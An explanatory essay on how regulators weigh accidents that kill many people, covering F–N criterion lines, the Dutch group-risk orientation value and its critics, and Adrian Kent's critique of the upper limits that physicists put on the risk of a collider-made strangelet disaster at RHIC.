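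This sort of harm depends on who dies and what share of a group they make up. A train crash that killed 144 strangers from across the country would not damage any one community as badly as Aberfan did, but it would appear at the same place on an F–N curve. Dying together can also spare people grief. Thomas Schelling, an economist whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. If they fly separately, one on each aircraft, one of them will die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, they have a three in four chance of all surviving, and otherwise all four die, leaving hardly anyone in the family to grieve. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, and Schelling thought society should encourage them to take the same plane.

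The argument is stronger for disasters on the scale of a whole country. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a 1 in a million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein argued that losing two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. That is plausible, because the survivors would also lose much of what their economy and government depend on. But it doesn't follow that a chemical accident with 200 deaths is more than ten times as bad as one with 20.

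A large accident can also overwhelm emergency services. A hospital that could save 100 burns patients over a year might lose some of them if they all arrived on one night. These extra deaths belong in N, the estimated death toll. If analysts include them there and also give each death extra weight because hospitals would be crowded, they count the same harm twice.

Accidents also damage trust and disrupt services. In October 2000 a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield and killed four people. Railtrack imposed speed restrictions across the network while it looked for similar cracks. The restrictions disrupted services for months, and the company went into administration a year later. The Ladbroke Grove crash had killed almost eight times as many people but disrupted the network far less.

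An accident's knock-on effects can include further deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gigerenzer (2004) estimated in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* that more people died on the road because they avoided flying than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. A regulator who wants to save as many lives as possible should count such deaths in full. They are a reason to prevent any accident that would frighten people off a safer form of transport, however many people the accident itself would kill.

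In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff developed this idea into a criticism of weighting deaths at all. They examined the common proposal that the harm of an accident grows as N^a, where N is the number of deaths and a is greater than 1. They argued that no function of N was adequate, because accidents are signals of future trouble. A train crash with many deaths may change little if everybody already understands how trains crash. A minor accident in an unfamiliar technology may suggest that its owners do not control it, and lead to lost business, new regulation and opposition to similar plants. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to costly changes at reactors across the United States.

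Hatfield fits this account, since the broken rail showed that Railtrack did not know the condition of its own track. The argument supports taking some accidents very seriously, but it does not support a steeper line, which would make the rules stricter for familiar kinds of accident that kill many people and do nothing about alarming ones that kill few.

The reaction to a signal can also be mistaken, so regulators need to ask why people would react before they put a cost on the reaction. If people abandon a safe technology because of a misunderstanding, better information might prevent the harm more cheaply than new equipment. If an accident reveals a real fault in other plants, finding it is useful, and not all of the repair cost should count as harm from the accident.

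A final argument is that society's laws and safety record already show its aversion to disasters. Rasbash, a fire safety engineer, made this argument in *Criteria for Decisions on Acceptability of Major Fire and Explosion Hazards*. He plotted fatal fires in Britain from 1963 to 1973 and used foreign fires to extend the curve to larger numbers of deaths. For fires that started outside the home, the curve had an average slope of −2 between 1 and 100 deaths, which he took as evidence of a strong traditional aversion to catastrophe. He also pointed out that large fires had led to legislation. For example, a fire in a Liverpool department store was the main reason for an act on safety in offices and shops.

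The slope of past accidents is weak evidence of what people want. Few buildings hold 100 people, and fewer would trap them all, so fires with 100 deaths would be rare even if nobody gave them extra weight. The laws are better evidence, because Parliament responded to disasters. But it may have responded because a disaster made a known danger hard to ignore, or exposed a gap in the rules, rather than because MPs thought each death in a large fire was worse than a death in a small one.

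### Arguments against extra weight

Someone who dies in a train crash loses no more than someone who dies alone under a train. If a regulator gives the death in the crash 2.8 times the weight of the other, the family of the person who died alone could reasonably ask why that life mattered less. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) reports in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* that many people find such a difference irrational or even morally repugnant. She cites researchers who argue that officials have a duty to save as many lives as they can with the money available, which means giving every death equal weight.

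As the choice between signalling and platforms showed, a premium can also lead to more deaths overall, unless the railway can afford both projects or one measure prevents both kinds of accident.

Economists reach the same conclusion from what people would pay for their own safety. In Linnerooth-Bayer's example, each of 1,000 people faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death this year, either independently or from a single accident that would kill them all. If people care only about their own survival, they would pay the same to remove either risk, so removing either would have the same value in a cost-benefit analysis.

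Linnerooth-Bayer thinks the matter is still open, because people may care about more than their own chance of survival. The calculation leaves out what relatives and neighbours would pay, and anyone who wants their town to survive might pay more to prevent the single accident. In a review for HSE, Michael Spackman similarly distinguished people's interests as users of a service from their views as citizens. A passenger buying a ticket may not care how many others would die in a crash, but the same person may care when voting on how to run the railways.

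These arguments show that each death should count equally. Two accidents that kill the same number of people may still not be equally bad, because one may also destroy a village or close a railway.

### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

Many people want risks shared fairly, so that nobody bears much more than their neighbours. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proved that this preference conflicts with giving extra weight to large accidents, if an accident's harm depends only on the number of deaths.

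Suppose a planner must choose between two ways of placing a danger near two people. In the first, one person will certainly die and the other is safe. In the second, each has an independent 50% chance of death. Both options have an expected death toll of one. The second is fairer, but a planner who prefers it must accept a 25% chance that both people die in return for a 25% chance that neither does.

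The same conflict arises with any pair of independent risks. Let the two people's chances of death be p and q, and let D(1) and D(2) be the harm of one death and of two. Exactly one person dies with probability p + q − 2pq, and both die with probability pq. The expected harm is therefore

(p + q) × D(1) + pq × [D(2) − 2 × D(1)]

If the planner keeps p + q fixed and makes the risks more equal, pq rises, and is largest when p = q. This reduces the expected harm only if the term in square brackets is negative, meaning that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. If harm grows as N^a, this requires a to be below 1. If a is above 1, a planner minimising expected harm would concentrate the danger on one person, because that reduces the chance of two deaths.

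Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott tested this choice on the public in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982). The first option was the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100. The second gave each member of the group an independent 1 in 100 chance of death, which carries about a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 people, 100 chose the first option, apparently giving up fairness to avoid a larger toll. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people chose the second option, so it is unclear whether most people would put fairness or avoiding a larger toll first.

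Keeney's result depends on the risks being independent, but in the accidents that societal risk criteria cover, they are linked. If a coin toss decides which of two people will die, each has a 50% chance of dying but both cannot die, so the planner can be fair without risking a larger toll. At the other extreme, a toxic cloud might kill everyone downwind or nobody. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich worked out when fairness still conflicts with avoiding large death tolls if risks are linked.

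British regulators also avoid part of the problem by limiting individual risk separately, so they don't need one function of deaths to achieve both aims. The criteria for individual and societal risk can still conflict. Moving a hazardous plant from beside one family's farm to the edge of a town might reduce the highest individual risk but increase the number of people one accident could kill.

### Weight on numbers, dread and uncertainty

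People who call for a steeper criterion line are often concerned about something other than the number of deaths. British Rail's higher value combined several concerns in one figure. Separating them matters because they affect a criterion line differently.

Dread concerns how people die, and it applies to one death as much as to a hundred. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports two studies of dread commissioned by HSE. For the first, a team from Newcastle questioned 78 people in small groups in Newcastle, Norwich, Edinburgh and London in late 2003. Participants learned their approximate risk from two unnamed causes of death and chose which risk to increase, usually by 10 or 30 in 50 million. They then said how large that increase would have to be before they switched to the other cause. Afterwards they answered similar questions with the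 causes named. Someone who would accept an extra 20 in 50 million from car accidents to avoid an extra 10 in 50 million from train accidents gave the train risk twice the weight. The team measured dread by how much participants' answers changed once they knew the causes.

People clearly dreaded murder, train accidents, drowning and fires in public places, and had little or no special dread of being hit by a car as a pedestrian. But they also gave less weight to risks that were already very small, which roughly cancelled out their dread of train accidents. The team recommended one value for all the causes it studied, equal to the road figure of £1.38 million.

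The second team, from East Anglia, Durham and London, asked people to judge as citizens rather than for their own safety. Participants chose between ways of preventing 10, 15, 25 or 50 deaths that differed in the victims' age, their suffering before death and who was to blame. They gave higher priority to preventing a death if the victim was young, suffered for a long time or died through someone else's fault. They also gave much higher priority to preventing the deaths of rail passengers than those of car drivers, but the drivers in the questions were at fault. When the team adjusted for this, the value of preventing a rail death was only 1.16 times that for a car user. The study varied the number of deaths a programme would prevent, not the number in one accident, so it is not evidence for or against giving disasters extra weight.

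If people do dread a kind of death, regulators can value preventing it more highly. HSE, for example, has argued for doubling the value of preventing a death from cancer. Doubling the weight of every death halves the permitted frequency at every point on a criterion line, so the line moves down but its slope stays the same. Dread might therefore support a lower line for nuclear accidents than for chemical ones, but it would not support a steeper one.

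Linnerooth-Bayer separates aversion to large numbers of deaths from aversion to a shared fate, where one event decides what happens to everyone and no individual can influence it. She thinks the second is easier to defend ethically. Lack of control is also a concern about the kind of accident, because a passenger killed by a signal failure had no control over it even if nobody else died.

Wider costs should be counted separately from deaths. Suppose one rail crash would kill 30 people and cause £50 million of disruption, while another would kill four but expose a fault that costs £500 million across the network. At £2 million per death, the total harm is £110 million for the first and £508 million for the second. A criterion line cannot rank the second as worse, because it always permits accidents with four deaths at least as often as accidents with 30. Estimates of disruption are rough,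 but an operator can show its assumptions and others can challenge them. Weighting deaths with an exponent hides the same assumptions in one number and applies them to every accident.

Caution about uncertain estimates is the best reason to demand a lower calculated frequency for some large accidents. Suppose analysts calculate that a plant will have a disaster once in 10 million years, but there is a 10% chance that they have missed something and the true figure is once in 100,000 years. The average frequency is

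0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.00000109 per year

or about once in 900,000 years, which is 11 times the calculated figure. A regulator who wanted the true risk to be no more than 1 in 10 million could reasonably ask for a much lower calculated frequency, while giving each death exactly the same weight.

Estimates for rare disasters are often the most uncertain, so this caution can look like aversion to large numbers of deaths. It could justify a steeper line on a graph of calculated frequencies if uncertainty grew steadily with the death toll, but uncertainty doesn't always grow that way. Railways have long records of collisions, including some that killed dozens of people, whereas a new chemical process may have no record of even small accidents. It is better to adjust each estimate for its own uncertainty, because the adjustment can then shrink as operators learn more about the plant.

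For accidents that kill tens or hundreds of people, a slope of −1 is therefore easier to defend than −2. The public surveys give little support for a large premium, and an accident's wider consequences do not follow the number of deaths closely enough to set a slope. The case for extra weight is stronger for accidents that could kill so many people that the survivors could not keep their society working, a scale far beyond anything the railway surveys covered.

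## The Dutch limit and the case against criterion lines

The Netherlands chose a slope of −2 for its industrial sites. The Dutch line, F = 0.001/N², allows accidents killing 10 or more people once in 100,000 years, 100 or more once in 10 million years, and 1,000 or more once in a billion years. It was never a binding limit, and since 2024 Dutch law has focused more on mapping where an accident could kill people. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), Evans and Verlander argued that criterion lines of any slope lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgments.

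### A value that authorities could exceed

Dutch officials developed their approach in the early 1980s for liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to other dangerous substances. For two decades the figures appeared only in policy papers. The fireworks explosion at Enschede in 2000 sped up work on a law, and in 2004 the government issued the *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen*, a decree on the danger that industrial sites pose to people outside them. It was published in the Staatsblad, the official gazette.

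The decree set a binding limit on individual risk, generally 1 in a million per year at homes, schools and hospitals. Its rules on societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk, were looser. Before a province or council licensed a site or allowed building near one, it had to compare the group risk with the three frequencies above. It also had to report how many people were nearby, what could reduce the risk, how the emergency services could respond and whether people could get to safety. The authority could then approve a risk above the line if it explained why. According to TU Delft, a risk below the line needed an explanation too.

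The government called the line an "orientation value" and did not make it binding, because a fixed limit, whether on frequency or on people per hectare, would be hard to apply in a land-use plan. It promised to decide by 2005 how the law should treat group risk. In 2020 there was still no hard limit, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a national network of safety specialists.

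At 100 deaths on an F–N graph, the line of slope −1 through the HSE point is at 1 in 10,000 per year. The BSL in Target 9 is ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000. The Dutch line is a hundred times lower again, at 1 in 10 million, the same as the BSO. The Dutch line meets the lower line that HSE used for chemical sites at 10 deaths, and is below all the British figures beyond 100 deaths. The chemical works described earlier has about a fifth of the risk that the line through the HSE point allows, but its frequency is 44 times the Dutch limit at 20 deaths and 400 times the limit at 200.

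HSE describes a risk above its point as intolerable, whereas a Dutch authority could accept a risk above the line. The figures also cover different deaths. Dutch analysts usually count people who die within two or three weeks, and leave out road users and the site's own workers, while Target 9 includes cancers over the following century. Ale (2005) compared the British and Dutch systems in *Tolerable or Acceptable* and found that they led to very similar land use and levels of risk. A strict figure with exceptions may have much the same effect as a lenient one combined with a duty to keep reducing the risk.

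### Maps instead of curves

The Environment Act came into force on 1 January 2024 and changed how authorities deal with group risk. A review of the old policy had found that the F–N curve did not fit the way politicians and residents thought about danger. Planners also tended to use the calculation to test well-advanced plans, when it was too late to discuss moving buildings or making the source of the danger safer.

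Under the Act, every activity with dangerous substances has "attention areas" around it, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. In the version that Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving described, a fire area covers places where heat could exceed 10 kilowatts per square metre, and a toxic cloud area extends at most 1.5 kilometres. Analysts ignore accidents below a cut-off frequency, which was 1 in a billion per year at the time, although officials were considering 1 in 100 million. Above the cut-off, an accident's frequency does not affect the areas. Councils can require stronger construction for new buildings in fire and explosion areas, and must do so for buildings such as hospitals and primary schools, whose occupants cannot easily escape.

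Authorities must still take into account the chance of an accident killing ten or more people, and some still use the old line, the orientation value, to do so. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) calls for numerical evidence that safety measures work where the risk already exceeds the orientation value. Local rules in Gemeenteblad (2026), the municipal gazette, call for a standard justification where the risk is probably below it.

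Den Breejen (2025), in *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, reports from his work as a safety consultant that many councils also use the level of group risk to decide whether new buildings need protection. In those places, developers may now have to pay for fire-resistant walls because of a figure that was once used to make officials explain their decisions.

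### Judging a plant by its worst point

A plant meets a criterion line only if its F–N curve is on or below the line at every number of deaths. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, express this as a measure of intolerability, v:

v = the largest value of F(N) / C(N) for any N

Here C(N) is the frequency that the line permits for N or more deaths. The curve just touches the line if v is 1, and is 20% above it at its worst point if v is 1.2. A regulator who prefers the plant with the lowest v is following a minimax rule, which means choosing the option with the smallest maximum, so only the worst point on each curve affects the choice.

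The line F = 0.01/N passes through the HSE point. Of two hypothetical plants, plant S has only one possible accident, while plant M could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve follows the line over that whole range.

| | Plant S | Plant M |
|---|---|---|
| Possible accidents | One, killing 100 people | Any number of deaths from 1 to 1,000 |
| Frequency per year | 1.2 in 10,000 | 0.01/N for N or more deaths |
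| Intolerability (v) | 1.2 | 1 |
| Verdict | Fails | Passes |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.012 | 0.075 |

Plant M has a fatal accident about once a century, and half of these accidents kill one person. It has 0.075 expected deaths per year, the figure worked out earlier for a plant exactly on this line. So Plant M, which passes, kills about six times as many people on average as the plant that fails. Høj makes a similar comparison in *F-N Criterion lines* between two plants that are both just acceptable. The single-accident plant, which is exactly on the line, has 0.01 expected deaths per year, and the other has 7.5 times as many.

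Plant M is worse even for someone who cares only about large accidents. Its accidents with 100 or more deaths are almost as frequent as the accident at plant S, and nearly all of them kill more than 100 people. These accidents alone cause 0.033 expected deaths per year, almost three times the total for plant S.

The line could also lead operators to spend money in the wrong place. Plant S would pass if its operator reduced the frequency of its accident by a sixth, which would prevent 0.002 deaths per year. If the operator of plant M eliminated every accident except one that killed 1,000 people once in 100,000 years, that would prevent 0.065 deaths per year, but v would still be 1.

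Jongejan's doctoral thesis at Delft, *How safe is safe enough?* (2008), shows why a fixed line causes this problem. Suppose a plant could have an accident killing 10 people once in 100 years and another killing 100 people once in 10,000 years. An official considers this just tolerable and draws a criterion line along the plant's curve. Engineers then rule out the larger accident. If harm grows with the square of the number of deaths, that accident made up half the total harm, so the official should now tolerate the smaller one twice as often, once in 50 years. But the criterion still limits it to about once in 100 years. The unchanged criterion would be right only if killing 100 people were no worse than killing 10.

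### The boundary of the system

Whether a site meets a criterion line also depends on what the regulator counts as one site. Suppose two neighbouring plants could each have an accident killing 100 people, with a frequency of 0.8 in 10,000 per year. Both meet the line F = 0.01/N, which allows 1 in 10,000. If one company buys both and the regulator treats them as a single site, the combined frequency is 1.6 in 10,000 and the site fails, although the risk to people living nearby hasn't changed. Conversely, a company whose site failed could try to pass by splitting it into two legal entities.

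Evans and Verlander made the same point about airlines, according to Jongejan. Moving some flights from one airline to another can change which airline is acceptable, even though the same aircraft fly the same routes.

The Dutch decree of 2004 was open to this problem because its figures applied to each site separately. The government decided against limits on the combined risk of neighbouring sites, which it thought would be difficult to administer and enforce. Jongejan adds that the decree removed an obstacle to splitting a site. Previously, the workers in each half would have counted as neighbours of the other half, and the limit on individual risk would probably have forced one half to close. In Britain, Target 9 partly avoids the problem by covering a whole licensed site, but the site boundary is also a convention.

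Roads and railways have no obvious boundary. The Dutch orientation value for transport applies to each kilometre of a route and is ten times higher than the value for an industrial site. It is 1 in 10,000 per year for 10 or more deaths and 1 in a million per year for 100 or more (Staatsblad, 2013). Jongejan compares two routes of 25 kilometres. On the first, every kilometre just meets the criterion. On the second, one kilometre exceeds it by a factor of five and the rest have very little risk. The first route passes and the second fails, although the second's total risk is only about a fifth of the first's.

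Den Breejen explains that for a new development beside a railway, analysts include one kilometre of track in each direction and the people living within 200 metres of it. This area covers about 52 hectares, while many developments cover at most one or two. An apartment block 500 metres along the track can therefore determine whether new homes need special protection. He has even seen policies require protection for a new building that was shielded from the hazard by an older one built without such measures.

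### Inconsistent verdicts

An obvious fix is to give larger systems a larger allowance. TU Delft's textbook derives the Dutch line this way, by sharing a national limit among 1,000 independent sites. With 2,000 sites, each would get half as much. Jongejan suggests sharing a national allowance according to the quantity of dangerous substances each site or route handles, adjusted for how hazardous they are. He concedes this is not scientifically rigorous. If the two neighbouring plants above had a joint allowance of 2 in 10,000, they would pass together as well as separately.

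Evans and Verlander's more serious charge is that verdicts can be inconsistent even with this repair. If two systems are both exactly at their limits, the pair should be exactly at its combined limit. Evans and Høj give a counterexample in which each system has the line F = 1/N. One has an accident killing 10 people once in 10 years, and the other has an accident killing 100 people once in 100 years. Both have a v of 1. Together they may have twice the frequency, so their line is 2/N:

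- At 10 deaths, the combined frequency is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 per year and the limit is 0.2, a ratio of 0.55.
- At 100 deaths, the combined frequency is 0.01 per year and the limit is 0.02, a ratio of 0.5.

The pair's v is therefore 0.55, as though it had little more than half the permitted risk. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would fail with a v of 1.5, but the pair would pass with a v of about 0.83. This happens because the two systems have their worst points at different numbers of deaths, and each has spare allowance at the other's worst point.

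The same inconsistency arises when a regulator is uncertain about a single plant. Suppose a company will build either plant X or plant Y, with even odds, depending on which contract it wins. The regulator applies the line F = 0.01/N. Analysts can average the two plants' curves, as they do when the wind direction is uncertain.

| | F(10) per year | F(100) per year | v | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
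| Plant X, one accident killing 10 | 0.0015 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| Plant Y, one accident killing 100 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| X or Y, with even odds | 0.000825 | 0.000075 | 0.83 | 0.015 |
| Permitted by the line | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1 | |

The regulator would approve the project today but reject it once the company learned which contract it had won, whichever it was. Decision theorists call such preferences incoherent. Expected deaths are the same in all three cases, so a regulator who relied on them would have no reason to change the decision.

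### Minimising expected disutility

Evans and Verlander proposed that regulators should instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. This requires a function u(N) that gives the harm of an accident with N deaths. Analysts multiply each accident's frequency by its harm and add the results:

expected disutility = sum of f × u(N)

Expected deaths is one example, with u(N) = N, and HSE's risk integral is another, with u(N) = N^1.4. A regulator can then compare designs or safety measures by how much harm each would prevent for its cost.

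Because the harm from different accidents adds up, two systems that are each within their limits are together within the sum of those limits, and two that each exceed their limits together exceed the sum. Averaging over uncertain outcomes causes no reversals either. But if every plant gets the same fixed limit, the result still depends on where the boundary between plants is drawn. With a limit of 0.075 expected deaths per year, two plants with 0.04 each would pass separately and fail as one site. This problem disappears only if the limits are added together too, or if the regulator compares safety measures without setting a limit for each plant.

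### Replies on behalf of criterion lines

One reply is that regulators use a line for screening and don't base the whole decision on it. In Britain, even after plant M passed, its operator would still have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Jongejan criticises lines but accepts them as rough practical tools on similar grounds. He objects mainly to using the same line everywhere, because reducing risk costs much more at some sites than at others.

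This reply is convincing where somebody examines the plants that pass. It is weaker where inspectors are told not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, as they were in HSE's withdrawn guidance, because a plant like M might then get little further scrutiny. It fails where a council uses the level of group risk to decide automatically whether a building needs protection. Den Breejen thinks the level of group risk can still be useful for large developments, because they contribute more of the risk and their layout affects it.

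Supporters also say that lines are easy to understand. *Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy TÜV Rheinland, calls them "undoubtedly helpful when used in context" because they clearly show how the frequency of accidents relates to their size. It adds that a steep line favours designs with less potential to kill many people. Engineers seem to find the graphs useful. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, they are the most widely used societal criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk in decisions about dams. But the Dutch review found that they did not work well for politicians and residents, who also need to understand the decision. In any case, an F–N curve can show frequency and size without a criterion line, and a disutility function can also favour designs with smaller accidents.

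The strongest objection to expected disutility is that there is no agreed disutility function. HSE came to doubt its own exponent of 1.4. The form of the function is also open to question. Jongejan, drawing on work by Tim Bedford, points out that people's view of an accident killing ten may depend on how many smaller accidents there have been. If so, adding up the harm of separate accidents would be wrong.

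However, a criterion line also contains weights. For plants with a single possible accident, a slope of −2 is equivalent to making harm grow with the square of the number of deaths. Høj calculates that if preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, an accident killing 100 people would count as a loss of 70 billion francs, and one killing 1,000 as a loss of 7 trillion. The world's annual output was less than 100 trillion at the time. By contrast, Jongejan found that the Dutch government's cost-benefit analyses for dikes gave every death the same value, however many people a flood would kill.

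Many decisions also do not require agreement on exact weights. If harm grows with the square of the number of deaths, plant S scores 1.2 and plant M about 20, so plant M is still much worse. Plant S comes out worse only if nearly all the increase in harm occurs between 84 and 100 deaths, as it does under a rule like Target 9, which counts only whether an accident kills at least 100 people. A regulator could use the F–N curve to show the pattern of risk, rank the options by expected deaths, and check whether the ranking changes when large accidents get more weight.

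## Extending the criteria to everyone: the particle collider dispute

In July 1999 *The Sunday Times* ran an article headed "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth" about a new particle collider on Long Island, New York. Physicists examined the danger, published upper limits on the chance of a disaster, and described them as reassuring. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied those limits by the world's population and concluded that the limits alone were not reassuring. He also calculated the limit that ordinary safety policy would require for an accident that killed everyone. Extending the British societal risk criteria to the same case gives answers that differ by many powers of ten.

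### The feared disasters

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashed gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light to study a state of matter that existed in the early universe. Its first gold collisions took place in 2000, and its beams last collided in February 2026 (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026, *The many lives of RHIC*).

Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, traces the scare to a March 1999 magazine article that alarmed some readers. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the possible disasters. Seven scientists had held a similar review at Berkeley in 1978, meeting for a day and a half to consider whether an accelerator might create matter that swallowed the Earth. They concluded in a one-page paper that it would not, partly because similar natural collisions had never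 destroyed the Moon.

The Brookhaven review considered whether the collider might create a black hole, trigger a collapse of empty space into a lower energy state, or produce a "strangelet". *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a revised version of the review by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, deals mostly with strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat this until it had consumed the planet.

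For that to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to stop in ordinary matter, they would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to make one. Jaffe and colleagues considered each condition unlikely. The extremely hot collisions, for example, were unlikely to produce strangelets, which would be cold and dense. One model, which they thought greatly overestimated the danger, gave a 2 in 10^35 chance of producing a typical dangerous strangelet during RHIC's life. But physicists could not calculate the properties of strange matter with confidence, so Jaffe and colleagues also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

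### Limits from the Moon and the stars

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, including heavy nuclei, that have been colliding with the Moon and with one another for billions of years. If such collisions could start a disaster, some should already have done so. The more collisions there have been without a disaster, the smaller the chance that the next will cause one.

This argument works very well for the collapse of empty space. About 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us by now. RHIC was expected to produce 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the chance that it would cause a collapse is at most about 2 in 10^36.

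For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on its surface about 10^28 times, with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator. Most strangelets formed there would break up as they ploughed through the soil, so the physicists counted only one collision in a million, which left 10^22. Since the Moon is still there, the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet should be no more than about 1 in 10^22. For all of RHIC's collisions, that gives

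2 × 10^11 / 10^22 = 2 in 10^11, or 1 in 50 billion

The limit is much weaker if strangelets form only at RHIC's higher energy, or only from nuclei as heavy as gold, because fewer cosmic rays are that energetic or that heavy. If both conditions apply, the Moon provides no useful limit.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that strangelets formed only from very heavy nuclei, only at RHIC's energy or above, and almost at rest relative to the colliding pair. Strangelets like that would leave a collision on the Moon at nearly the speed of light and break up, but could survive at RHIC, where the two beams meet head-on. The physicists therefore looked at cosmic rays that meet head-on in space. With p as the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, their calculation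 runs as follows:

1. Over ten billion years, these collisions would leave an average of 10^16 × p strangelets in the gas that forms a star.
2. Each contaminated star would eventually explode. A galaxy with 25 billion stars would have 2.5 × 10^16 × p such explosions a year.
3. Astronomers see at most about five exploding stars per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Strangelets could not add more than half that number, or 0.0025 a year, without astronomers noticing, so p is below 1 in 10^19.
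4. RHIC would produce 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so its chance of destroying the Earth is below 2 in a billion per year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years.

The limit would be a hundred times weaker if strangelets consumed stars much more slowly than planets. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) examined how such limits could fail. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that the argument from exploding stars had one serious gap. A strangelet that lasted a millionth of a second could stop in matter at RHIC and start growing, while one made in space would decay long before it reached a star.

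### The limits as expected deaths

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the probabilities by the six billion people then alive. Doing this for each of the ten-year limits gives:

| Evidence | Chance of disaster, at most | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron nuclei at lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main case | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
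| Moon, gold nuclei at lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold nuclei at RHIC's energy | no limit | no limit |

These are upper limits, not estimates, so the true chance may be zero. Kent acknowledged that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against strangelets convincing, but he objected that people had presented the limits as sufficient even without those arguments. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists who derived the limit from exploding stars, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population. Kent replied that politicians would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

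Some of the reassurances were wrong. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their upper limit on the risk, the expected number of disasters in that time is one, which means a 63% chance of at least one. The first version of the Brookhaven review called a limit of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent later guessed how that mistake arose. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly not have survived. If RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, cosmic rays would have made only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance. After Kent's criticism, the reviewers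 removed the phrase and declined to say what chance would be acceptable.

Kent thought expected deaths probably understated the harm. He took it as a standard principle that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one, so a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Surveys of rail passengers and the public found little extra aversion to accidents that kill many people at once, but the accidents in those surveys killed tens of people, not everyone.

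Expected deaths also leave out everyone who would have been born later. Kent assumed that ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, with lives of 100 years:

10^10 × 10^9 / 100 = 10^17 lives

That is more than ten million times the number of people alive. Kent conceded that it is hard to say who suffers this loss, since people who are never born cannot miss anything. He suggested asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Anyone who thinks so values future lives highly, because the immediate death tolls are nearly the same. He did not know which answer most people would give.

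### The limit that ordinary policy would require

To find an acceptable probability, Kent started from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it was below 1 in a million per year. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people, which makes 0.000005 expected deaths per year. An accident that killed six billion would cause the same number of expected deaths at a frequency of

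0.000005 / 6,000,000,000 = 8 in 10^16 per year

He rounded this to 1 in 10^15 and argued that the chance of a global disaster should be much smaller still. Counting future lives made the figure ten million times stricter, at 1 in 10^22 per year.

Kent's choice of five deaths is the weak step. The board's figure limits the risk to each individual in the most exposed group, whatever the group's size, and Kent himself says such a group can range from a few people to a few hundred. If an accident killed 300, the same policy would permit 0.0003 expected deaths per year, and the limit for a global disaster would be 5 in 10^14, about 50 times less strict than Kent's. Even so, the main upper bound that exploding stars put on the risk is 40,000 times higher than this limit.

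Kent also considered the argument that a small chance of the experiment leading to a discovery that one day saves many lives could offset a small chance of disaster. He accepted this in part, but pointed out that it would make the risk justified rather than negligible, and the physicists had not argued that the risk was justified.

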